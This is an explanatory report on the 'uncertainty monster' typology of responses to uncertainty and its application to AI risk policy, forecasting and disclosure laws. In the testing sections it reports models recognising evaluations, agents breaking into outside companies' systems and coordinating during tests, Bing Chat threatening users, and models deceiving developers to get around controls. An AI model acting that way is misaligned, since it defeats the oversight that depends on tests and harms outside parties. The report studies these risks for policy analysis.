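# The "uncertainty monster" typology and how people respond to uncertainty about AI risk

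## What an uncertainty monster is, and the responses that have been named

In research on how science informs environmental policy, an "uncertainty monster" is uncertainty that fits two categories people consider mutually exclusive, such as knowledge and ignorance, or facts and values. In *Uncertainty as a monster in the science-policy interface*, the Dutch environmental researcher Jeroen van der Sluijs (2005) used the term to sort scientists' responses to uncertainties that are hard to tame into four types: exorcism, adaptation, embracement and assimilation. Judith Curry and Peter Webster (2011) reworked his list for climate science in *Climate Science and the Uncertainty Monster*, naming five responses: hiding, exorcism, simplification, detection and assimilation. Their list is often misattributed to van der Sluijs.

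Both lists were written with environmental risks in mind, and they describe the science–policy interface, meaning the settings where experts advise decision-makers, such as assessment panels, advisory bodies and hearings. The debate about AI risk, the possibility that artificial intelligence causes serious harm up to and including human extinction, resembles those cases in at least one way. Officials ask experts what will happen, but the experts don't know and disagree with each other.

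### From taboo to technology to uncertainty

The idea began in anthropology. The fullest free account is by van der Sluijs (2007), in *Uncertainty and Precaution in Environmental Management*, a review of a 2004 conference in Copenhagen. He starts with Mary Douglas's *Purity and Danger* (1966), a study of traditional cultures. People order the world in pairs, such as human and animal, or organism and machine. Douglas showed that these pairs differ between cultures because people learn them from each other rather than from nature. Something that fits both categories in a pair disturbs the people who rely on that distinction.

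Martijntje Smits, a Dutch philosopher of technology, applied this idea to new technologies. She wanted to explain why the same technology, such as genetically modified organisms, could both repel and fascinate the public. She argued that this happens when a technology fits two categories at once, as a modified crop is both a living plant and a piece of engineering, and she called such things monsters. In *Taming monsters*, Smits (2006) found it "fairly fruitless" to assume, as experts often do, that better information about a technology will cure public aversion to it. She also found that this assumption often causes further polarization. Both findings are what we would expect if the aversion comes from mixing categories rather than from a lack of information.

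Van der Sluijs kept the theory and changed the monster. In his version the disturbing object is the uncertainty itself, and the people it disturbs are mostly scientists and their clients in government. He gave five pairs of categories that get mixed up:

- knowledge and ignorance
- objective and subjective
- facts and values
- prediction and speculation
- science and policy

A computer projection of the climate in 2100 can mix all five. It rests on well-tested physics and also on processes nobody understands well. Experts fill the gaps with judgment, though the output looks like a measurement. Choosing what to model and which indicators matter involves value judgments. The projection holds only if a guess about future emissions is right. Governments want the projection because they have a policy to decide.

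Much uncertainty is not monstrous in this sense. A thermometer's error margin counts as knowledge because it can be stated as a probability distribution. Van der Sluijs's review also describes a scale of uncertainty that Warren Walker, Poul Harremoës and colleagues proposed in 2003. It runs from determinism (perfect knowledge) through statistical uncertainty (known probabilities), scenario uncertainty (a known range of outcomes with no credible basis for probabilities) and identified ignorance (not even the range is known) to total ignorance (people are unaware of their ignorance). The line between knowledge and ignorance starts to blur somewhere past statistical uncertainty, where experts can still say useful things but have no agreed way to quantify them.

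### Van der Sluijs's four responses

The four responses also come from Smits. They are styles of treating monsters that differ in how much abnormality they tolerate, and van der Sluijs looked for each of them in environmental science.

Exorcism means trying to remove uncertainty through more research. Exorcists believe that the puzzle has a solution and that objective science will find it. Van der Sluijs's example is a sentence from the 1990 first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research: "We are confident that the uncertainties can be reduced by further research." Exorcists also believe that the line between facts and values is real and good, and that scientists should defend it. Van der Sluijs expected them to fail in the long run, since research tends to turn up new uncertainties as it settles old ones. He included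 hiding under the same heading "for the sake of completeness". People may knowingly hide uncertainty because it does not suit a political agenda, to avoid a dispute, or for fear that outsiders will take it for poor science.

Adaptation means making uncertainty fit existing methods by quantifying it. Van der Sluijs writes that adapters dislike "anything that does not fit in a spreadsheet". Where no objective basis for a probability exists, they ask experts for subjective ones, which express how strongly each expert believes a claim, and revise them by Bayesian methods as evidence comes in. They can then use standard decision analysis, listing the options, weighting the value of each outcome by its probability, and picking the option with the highest total. Modellers adapt in a subtler way when they use scenarios. They keep the model itself as "objective science" and move the subjective parts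 into storylines about population, growth and energy that serve as inputs. Policymakers may argue about the storylines but not about the model. Van der Sluijs objects that this separation does not work. When the IPCC fed the same emission scenarios into different models, the results differed widely, so a good deal of the uncertainty was in the models.

Embracement means welcoming uncertainty, and two very different groups do this. One feels wonder at the "unfathomable complexity" of the living planet, or Gaia, and welcomes limits to the engineer's view that people can understand and control nature. The other, which includes industry lobbyists, uses the same uncertainties to deny that an environmental risk is real, and exaggerates them when that helps its case.

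Assimilation means giving uncertainty an explicit place in decisions and revising the categories that made it look abnormal. The other three responses treat those categories more or less as facts. The main example of assimilation is post-normal science, a term that Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz introduced for research on problems where facts are uncertain, values disputed, stakes high and decisions urgent. The name plays on "normal science", the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for puzzle solving within a framework that nobody questions. Normal science works well in a laboratory, but it is not enough when a government has to make a hard decision based on uncertain facts and no such framework exists.

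Funtowicz and Ravetz's remedy is an "extended peer community", in which officials, companies, campaigners and residents join the specialists in checking the quality of the work, from the framing of the problem onwards. The argument is partly democratic and partly about knowledge. Residents may know which local data are unreliable or notice effects nobody had thought to measure, and on a complex risk the scientists are sometimes lay people themselves. Since consensus on the truth is unlikely, van der Sluijs thought people should ask each party to make its position transparent instead of demanding a single certain answer.

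Van der Sluijs also suggested that, historically, one response tends to dominate a field until it fails, and then another rises. His review contains one episode that looks like such a shift. In January 1993 the advisers of the International Geosphere-Biosphere Programme, a large research programme on global change, concluded that reducing the uncertainties might not be feasible. A report on their meeting proposed that the programme aim for reliable estimates of probability instead, which is a move from exorcism to adaptation. One episode is weak evidence for a general pattern, though, and van der Sluijs offered the pattern only as something "we might see". He based his view that assimilation was on the rise on a conference of about 75 people, many of whom already worked on precaution. It may also matter that he described how exorcism and adaptation typically fail, but not how assimilation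 does.

### How four responses became five

Curry was much less settled on the list than the published paper suggests. An early version, which the journalist Keith Kloor reproduced in *Embracing (Climate) Uncertainty*, has five kinds of people: the denier, the reducer, the simplifier, the detective and the assimilator. Curry treated these as successive steps. She wrote that the IPCC was stuck at the third, and that her efforts to move it to the fourth had met with apparent calls to go back to the first. *The Uncertainty Monster*, the 2010 post that introduced the idea on her blog, changed the denier to "hiding" and used van der Sluijs's word "adaptation" for the third response. By June 2011, she had returned to "simplification" in the recap in *Taming the Uncertainty Monster* (Curry, 2011), which also included the closing section of the draft paper. That section recommends "detection and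 adaptation", whereas the 2010 post had recommended detection and assimilation, so readers have to check which response she means by "adaptation".

Sorted by what people actually do, the two lists line up like this:

| What people do | Van der Sluijs | Curry and Webster |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly keep uncertainty out of view | A form of exorcism | Hiding |
| Call for research to remove it | Exorcism | Exorcism |
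| Quantify it, often by expert judgment | Adaptation | Simplification |
| Welcome it in wonder at complexity | Embracement | No place |
| Magnify it to deny a risk | Embracement | Detection |
| Seek it out to test or audit a claim | No separate place | Detection |
| Give it an explicit place in decisions | Assimilation | Assimilation |

Two of these changes alter the judgment as well as the wording. "Adaptation" leaves open whether putting numbers on uncertainty is wise, while calling someone a "simplifier" implies they have done something wrong. Van der Sluijs grouped people who exaggerate doubt with the Gaia enthusiasts, whereas Curry and Webster put them under detection, with the honest researcher and the auditor. The new grouping is reasonable because all three look for weak spots, but it makes it harder to say in one word that somebody is looking in bad faith.

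Specialists in flood risk management have since added two more responses, denial and anesthesia. Denial is refusing to mention unwelcome uncertainty or admit that it exists. In anesthesia, a supervisory committee deliberates until it agrees, which puts the monster to sleep without removing the uncertainty. The specialists also object to classifying hiding as a form of exorcism, because a modeller who wants to remove uncertainty may welcome it as a reason to build a better model. Unlike Curry, they recommend quantifying uncertainty wherever probabilities are available and reserving assimilation for the rest. A hydrologist with a century of river levels has better reason to trust such probabilities than most people who work on novel risks.

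### The quarrel over the IPCC

Curry and Webster's main example was a sentence from the IPCC's fourth assessment, published in 2007. It said that greenhouse gases had "very likely" caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century, which the IPCC defines as a probability above 90%. Four scientists with leading roles in that assessment replied in the same journal. In *Comment on "Climate Science and the Uncertainty Monster"*, Hegerl, Stott and colleagues (2011) agreed that the topic mattered but listed four errors in what Curry and Webster had written about it.

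One error concerned aerosols, the airborne particles that on balance cool the planet. Curry and Webster had written that most of the model runs used aerosol figures inferred from observed temperatures, which would make the models' agreement with those temperatures circular. According to Hegerl and colleagues, the runs used figures calculated from emissions, and the estimates inferred from temperatures were a result of the attribution studies, not an input to them. Curry and Webster had also misread a chart as showing that every model underestimates natural temperature swings over periods of 40 to 70 years. The models are consistent with the record within the chart's error bars.

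The word "most" was also disputed. Curry and Webster thought a high likelihood for so imprecise a word was "rather meaningless". Hegerl and colleagues replied that it means more than 50%, though they allowed that printing the figure would have helped. In *The AR4 attribution statement*, the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2012) explained what the IPCC's sentence implies. Let x be the warming that greenhouse gases alone would have caused, as a percentage of the warming observed. (It can exceed 100 because other influences cooled the planet.) The IPCC claimed that x is above 50 with a probability of at least 0.9, which can be true whether the best estimate is 80 or 100. From a set of model runs, Schmidt estimated x at roughly 140, give or take 35, which would put the chance of x falling below 50 at under 1%. The IPCC allowed up to 10% because all the models might share a flaw. On this reading,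 the panel had added uncertainty to the models' results, and Schmidt found the charge that it ignored uncertainty "simply untenable".

Before publication, Curry posted two drafts of her and Webster's answer. The first, in Curry (2011), *Uncertainty Monster paper in press*, already contained the central argument that communicating uncertainty is different from characterizing it. The second, in Curry (2011), *Defending the Uncertainty Monster paper*, partly conceded the point about the chart. They wrote that it would have been more accurate to say that the uncertainties in models and observations are too large to detect human influence with confidence. This changed their premise but not their conclusion. On the word "most", they cited the InterAcademy Council, a body of science academies that had reviewed the IPCC and advised against assigning probabilities to imprecise statements.

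Curry and Webster's best point was about traceability. They wanted an independent team to be able to reach the same rating from the same material. Hegerl and colleagues said that the chapter explained how its authors had reached "very likely". They had started from the technical results and lowered the rating to account for the remaining uncertainties, listed in a table of more than three pages. But that explanation did not let another team reproduce the rating, and the InterAcademy Council had separately complained that it was unclear whose judgments the ratings reflected. Hegerl and colleagues were more convincing about the aerosols and the chart, but the gap in traceability was real, and they conceded that the IPCC could explain itself better to scientists outside the specialty.

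Labels such as "simplifier" mostly made the dispute more heated, and any progress came from someone going back to the chart or the procedure. Mark Boslough, a scientist who heard Curry give a banquet talk on the uncertainty monster in 2011, reported that she illustrated "uncertainty hiding" with a cartoon of the climatologist Michael Mann standing beside a sheeted monster and asking "what uncertainty?" In a later talk, *Stalking the uncertainty monster*, Curry (2015) used President Obama's web page on the scientific consensus as an example of ignoring the monster, and in her closing remarks she called him the leader of the "uncertainty deniers". When readers objected, she explained that she wanted a "shoe on the other foot effect". Keith Seitter, the director of the American Meteorological Society, had predicted in a column that the paper would anger many climate scientists and that people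 unconvinced of human-caused warming would hail it. He thought both reactions mistaken. Curry (2012) reprinted the column in *Keith Seitter on the 'uncertainty monster'*. She has kept the metaphor in her book *Climate Uncertainty and Risk*, where the chapter *The Climate Change "Uncertainty Monster"* (2024) traces some of the most acrimonious climate disputes to attempts to hide or simplify uncertainty.

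The labels lend themselves to this because several describe motives. A scientist who states a conclusion firmly may be hiding doubts or may have good evidence, and the statement reads the same either way, so calling it "hiding" requires evidence of what the scientist knew. Calling a request for more research "exorcism" is a criticism only if the research cannot reduce the uncertainty, and sometimes it can.

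### Why AI risk is a candidate

Maciej Kuziemski linked AI to this literature in May 2018 in *A Precautionary Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, published by Project Syndicate. He called AI "a perfect example of a 'post-normal' scientific puzzle" and named the conditions that Funtowicz and Ravetz had set: uncertain facts, conflicting values, high stakes and urgency. He argued that science can rarely help manage an innovation long before anyone can study its consequences, and that with AI humanity cannot wait. He was writing about the predictive algorithms of the time, but the conditions fit the larger worry about an AI catastrophe at least as well, since the systems that might cause one may not exist yet.

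Van der Sluijs's pairs also apply to AI risk. Suppose an expert tells a parliamentary hearing that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%. The figure looks like knowledge, but it is not based on a record of past AI catastrophes. It is one person's degree of belief, yet an official can enter it in a cost–benefit calculation as if someone had measured it. What counts as a catastrophe depends partly on values, and nobody can say exactly where prediction ends and speculation begins. In climate science, Hegerl and Curry had a temperature record to go back to. People who disagree about future AI systems often have nothing like it, so accusations of hiding or exaggerating uncertainty are easier to make and harder to settle.

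Calling AI itself a monster would follow Smits's original use of the word, for a technology that straddles categories such as organism and machine. That use bears on why AI unsettles people. The lists of van der Sluijs and of Curry and Webster apply instead to uncertainty about what AI will do, and they would apply just as well if nobody found AI uncanny.

No published work appears to have applied either list to AI risk, so the classification of AI cases in the following sections is this report's own interpretation. The statements and actions of each person or organisation are documented, but few of them would describe themselves as exorcists or adapters, and some would object to the label.

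## Hiding uncertainty and trying to remove it by research

Hiding is the only response in either list that is dishonest by definition. Van der Sluijs attributed it to political convenience, a wish to avoid disputes or a fear of looking unscientific. He returned to the political motive in a 2020 talk, *Science for policy under deep uncertainty*, listing "overselling certainty" to promote decisions as one of two strategies that dominate science advice. The fear of looking unscientific has some basis, since participants at the Copenhagen conference he reviewed thought that scientists may lose credibility by dwelling on uncertainty, though they may also lose legitimacy by leaving it out.

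An outsider usually sees only that some information is missing, though, not why. Accusing someone of hiding uncertainty therefore requires evidence that they knew of it and withheld it. Dated test results, internal messages or staff testimony could provide this evidence. A late or missing document can't, because the work may be unfinished.

### The charge against Google

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable AI model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. Google had pledged at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish this kind of information. On 2 April, a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

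The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*, published on 16 April 2025, listed tests for dangerous capabilities but gave no results from them. It described the main safety limitations as a tendency to refuse harmless requests and a tone that could be "preachy". According to TIME, Google added 17 pages of detail on 28 April. The 9 May version reported that the model had reached an alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google sets its alert thresholds well below the level at which it expects a significant risk of severe harm, and the model had not reached that level in any area.

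Whether Google hid anything depends on when it had the cyberattack result. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes two possible explanations from Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank. Google might not have finished its tests, or it might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding results until the full release, which would come close to hiding them.

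In the April version of the card, Google listed the dangerous-capability tests among evaluations held "prior to release", which suggests that it had results when it published the card without them. In the May version, Google removed "prior to release" from that passage and wrote that tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach the dangerous levels. This is consistent with Google releasing the model first and finishing the tests afterwards, but the new wording may also just reflect that the May card covered a second version of the model.

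Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". When 60 British parliamentarians accused it of a breach of trust that August, a spokesperson replied that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI", the government's AI Security Institute, as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. Google told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after release. In April it had not answered when asked about this, although it must have known the answer. On the public evidence, Google published late, arguably broke a promise and withheld a fact about who had tested the model, but nobody has shown that it hid uncertainty about what the model might do.

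This test will miss some real cases. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice that warns companies about engineers who report a possible design fault by email, since an opposing lawyer can later show the email to a jury. A company that follows such advice never creates the evidence that would prove the case against it. Avoiding lawsuits is a fourth motive for hiding uncertainty, and it matters more to a company than to the climate scientists van der Sluijs had in mind.

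### What disclosure laws would bring to light

California and New York have since made some of these disclosures compulsory. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. No later than the day they deploy a new frontier model (one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations), they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside testing. If the law had been in force and Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed that computing threshold, Google would have owed these summaries on 25 March. The law exempts models that a developer shares mainly to develop or evaluate them, so Google might have objected that the release was "experimental", as its head of product for Gemini did at the time. That would have been hard to argue, because Google offered the model to all its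 free users within days.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith, which depends partly on what the developer knew. A developer may black out trade secrets and security details in what it publishes, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. It must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could compare it with the public version.

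The law does not require a developer to state how confident it is in its results, so a summary can comply while leaving out the testers' doubts. A state office receives confidential assessments of the risk from models that a company uses only internally, as well as confidential reports of "critical safety incidents". From 2027 the public will get an annual digest of the incidents, with the names removed.

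The definition of an incident is narrow as well. Most of its categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. If a model broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody, that would probably not qualify under these categories. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it.

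New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same wording for deception, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers must disclose incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. Those provisions were the most likely to expose hiding, because an auditor or an employee can compare what a company knew with what it published. California protects whistleblowers, but mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents.

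### Research first, decisions later

Officials can practice exorcism in good faith. They treat the uncertainty as a temporary gap in knowledge, commission research to fill it, and put off the decision until the results arrive. The first two steps are ordinary science policy. Putting off the decision is the risky step, because waiting may leave it too late to act. Acting early may also be a mistake, and this conflict is called the evidence dilemma.

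In AI policy the nearest thing to exorcism is the call for "evidence-based" regulation. Its best-known statement is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers. They argued that scientific understanding should inform policy, and that a risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before it justifies "highly committal" measures. They also set four milestones:

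- a taxonomy of the ways AI could cause harm
- research on the marginal risk of each, meaning the danger AI adds to what already exists
- a taxonomy of possible policies
- a blueprint that matches policies to different conditions in society

Others went further. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep to existing regulation until people understood the marginal risks. While California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. They also feared for American competitiveness. The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it and asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". This reasoning is respectable, because a rule against a conjectured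 danger imposes costs at once and may protect nobody if the conjecture is wrong.

None of these people call themselves exorcists, but the label fits Casado's position fairly well. It fits Bommasani and his co-authors less well because a blueprint for different conditions is a way to prepare decisions before the uncertainty is gone.

Casper and colleagues replied that evidence about AI does not simply accumulate while governments wait, because companies hold much of it and release what suits them. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the product but never published a report on the failure. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, so they detect a model's openly prejudiced statements more readily than the subtler associations that remain after developers train those statements away. A record of success can also mislead people. The space shuttle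 Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and those successes made it easier for engineers to neglect the warnings. A government that acts only on existing evidence will therefore systematically neglect some risks, and it may never get the evidence it is waiting for unless rules compel disclosure.

They added a historical argument. Industries facing regulation over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change all asked for more proof while they funded doubt. To make the point, Casper and colleagues printed three unattributed quotations and invited readers to guess the sources. One came from a doctor's testimony to Congress on tobacco in 1965, one from Fred Singer's 1990 paper against climate action, and one from Lofgren's letter. They also found that five of the seventeen authors of *A Path* had for-profit affiliations that the article did not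 disclose, including a vice president at Meta. (The article now has a note that several authors have unlisted affiliations, but it doesn't name them.)

The complaint about undisclosed affiliations is fair, but the quotations are weaker evidence than they seem. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doctor was resisting existing evidence, whereas Lofgren was pointing out that most of the evidence did not exist. The list of precedents also contains only risks that turned out to be real. People who asked for more proof of a danger that never materialised are not remembered as merchants of doubt, though they would have sounded the same.

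The paper more usefully distinguishes between two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for instance by banning a use. Process rules govern how developers work, for instance by requiring them to register models, document tests or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence. They listed fifteen process measures and checked which governments had them in February 2025. The European Union had nine in full, and the United States had one, a government AI safety institute.

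They expected two objections. The first was that fifteen measures would burden developers. They answered that the largest companies had already promised to do the most demanding ones. Google's conduct a few weeks later suggests that such promises are unreliable, which if anything strengthens the case for a law. The second objection was that documentation would lead to stricter rules. They answered that this would happen only if policymakers found the documents persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy should work. They were too quick to call the cost of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", since they gave no estimate of it.

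The advocates of evidence-based policy have a good answer in their own text, which applies their high standard only to "highly committal" measures. They too called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, though they didn't specify what regulators should do about these. The two sides are therefore close on process rules. California eventually took a similar approach. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group, which recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn that advice into law, and Newsom signed it a year after the veto. The two sides still disagree about how much evidence would justify a substantive rule, such as blocking a release, and neither has named an amount.

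### Whether new heads grow

Van der Sluijs predicted that exorcism will fail "in the long run", writing that for each head of the monster that science chops off, "several new monster heads tend to pop up".

Safety testing offers some support for the idea that research can reveal new uncertainty. Developers built tests to settle, before release, what a model could and would do. For example, if a model stays below one of Google's alert thresholds, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the dangerous level. Then testers found that models had begun to recognise tests, and some wrote in their reasoning that the situation looked like an evaluation. If a model recognises a test, its good behaviour there is weak evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. Testers now have to work out what a model takes its situation to be, as well as what it can do.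 Google was already measuring something related in May 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 2 of 11 challenges on "situational awareness", roughly a model's grasp of its own circumstances.

The events of July to September 2026 count against the prediction. Until then, people who worried that AI agents might break into outside systems on their own initiative had to rely largely on argument and staged experiments. In August the evaluation organisation METR published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's platform during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and joined the attack. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its models had entered real systems during tests. Researchers still disagree about how often this will happen and why, but they now know that it can.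 Because this evidence came from accidents that were studied only afterwards, it is a weak argument for waiting.

A defender of van der Sluijs could argue that a new uncertainty appeared even here. Anthropic's testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, and the models discounted signs that the systems around them were real. Testers already worried that a model might recognise a test, and they now also have to worry that it might mistake the real world for one.

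If that counts, it is hard to see what would refute the prediction. "Tend to" allows for exceptions, "in the long run" sets no date, and almost any finding raises a further question that could be called a new head. The prediction also doesn't distinguish major new uncertainties from minor ones. A version that could fail would name a question and a deadline, for example that five years of research will not bring testers closer to agreement on whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour after release. Van der Sluijs may well be right about that question, but the same kind of forecast about whether agents can break into outside systems unprompted would already have failed.

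Officials also need to know which of the remaining questions affect the decision they are making. A government can require incident reports without knowing whether models can tell when they are being tested, but it needs to know this if it plans to approve a model for passing a test.

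## Turning uncertainty about AI risk into probabilities

Officials who must decide before research settles a question can ask experts how likely the harm is and base the decision on their answers. Van der Sluijs called this adaptation. People who put a probability on an AI catastrophe usually call their work forecasting or risk modelling.

An analyst first asks each expert for a single probability or a distribution over possible values. *Expert elicitation for uncertainty quantification*, part of a toolkit from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, describes this as a method for cases with little or no direct data. The analyst then combines the answers into one figure, typically a median or mean, and multiplies it by the size of the loss to get an expected loss.

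Van der Sluijs doubted the structure of climate models and also objected that they rely on value-laden assumptions and a value-laden framing of the problem. An expert who puts the risk from AI at 5% relies on similar assumptions and framing, which can't be seen from the number alone. The expert has to decide whether a future in which humans survive but lose all power counts as a catastrophe, and judge whether governments will regulate AI in the meantime. The estimate also depends on how the expert thinks an AI system would escape human control, and experts differ on this.

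### Tournaments and surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly about politics and economics. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to award a prize, so the institute rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts and for writing persuasive arguments. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

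Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months, debate had not materially changed either side's views. The researchers suspected that people look for confirmation of what they already believe when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by the result. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

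Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gave more mundane explanations. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual group, since 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, versus 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about human extinction from AI is common in that movement.

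The institute also surveyed the public, whose answers depended heavily on the format of the question. The median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in one version and 1 in 15 million in another, which asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. An employee of the institute guessed that the format would affect the tournament's participants less, because they had thought about the topic before or were used to probabilities.

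The outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known, and both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy and their views on long-run risk, so the results don't show that the experts are closer to the truth about extinction.

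In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% on nearly the same question from the audience at a public event at Harvard. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, so their answers mainly show how much estimates depend on who is asked.

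In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the researchers' question. The median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models had probably seen published polls in training, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. An official who asks several chatbots for the risk will therefore get much the same answer from each, and may wrongly conclude that researchers agree.

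Individual researchers have given higher figures. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites an estimate of about 50%, with no stated deadline, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates cover different time periods and conditions, so averaging them would be meaningless.

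Any estimate with a deadline also depends on when powerful AI arrives. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute defined AGI as commercially available AI that can outperform 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. If the panel does agree before 2100, the median expert expects this in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster expects it in 2047. Hubinger's decade ends before 2039, so he presumably either expects such systems sooner than the panel does or thinks less capable ones could be fatal.

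Forecast dates also depend on how the question is worded. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), researchers' median date differed by more than 69 years between a question about automating labour and one about AI that could do most jobs as well as a typical human.

### Building an estimate from scenarios

Risk modellers try to show the reasoning behind an estimate. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into two parts. Modellers first write out a scenario, a chain of causes that leads from a hazard to a harm. They then estimate the likelihood and severity of each step, using test results where available and expert judgment otherwise.

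Suppose a criminal gets an AI model to write an attack tool, the tool breaches a power company, and the blackout causes deaths in hospitals. If each step has a 10% chance and the steps are independent, the chance of all three happening is 1 in 1,000. But if a model that can write the tool would almost certainly get it past the company's defences, and a blackout would almost certainly cause deaths because the hospitals have poor backup power, the chance is close to 10%. Touzet and colleagues found that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. They also found that developers mostly measure what a model can do, which is only an input to a risk estimate.

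This partly answers van der Sluijs's objection, because a critic can dispute one step without rejecting the whole. It doesn't help with scenarios that nobody has thought of. Nuclear power and aviation combine their probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst events, but AI developers can't yet offer such guarantees because they train their systems instead of designing each part.

### When the averaging rule decides

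The method used to combine opinions can reverse a decision. In another invented example, a safety measure costs 1 unit and cuts the probability, p, of a catastrophe that would cost 1,000 units by a tenth. The measure saves 0.1 × p × 1,000 = 100p units on average, so it is worth its cost when p is above 1%.

Of nine experts, five say 0.2% and four say 10%. If the official uses the median, 0.2%, the measure saves only 0.2 units and the official rejects it. If the official uses the mean, about 4.6%, the measure saves about 4.6 units and the official adopts it. The geometric mean, which is the ninth root of the product of the nine figures, is about 1.1%, and the measure barely passes.

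There is a good argument for using the ordinary mean to calculate expected cost. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the mean gives the correct average loss, whereas the median would stay at 0.2% even if the four worried experts had said 90%. But a few extreme answers can dominate a mean. If 99 people say zero and one says 100%, the mean is 1%. The median can be unstable too, because it would jump from 0.2% to 10% if one of the five calmer experts switched to 10%.

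Real estimates have the same problem. If a measure were worth taking only when the risk exceeded 10%, the mean estimate in the 2023 survey would justify it but the median would not. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculated a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but argued that "means are misleading" when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. He preferred to say that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. In a discussion of the paper, the author defended a version of the geometric mean as the default but granted that there was a reasonable case for simple means.

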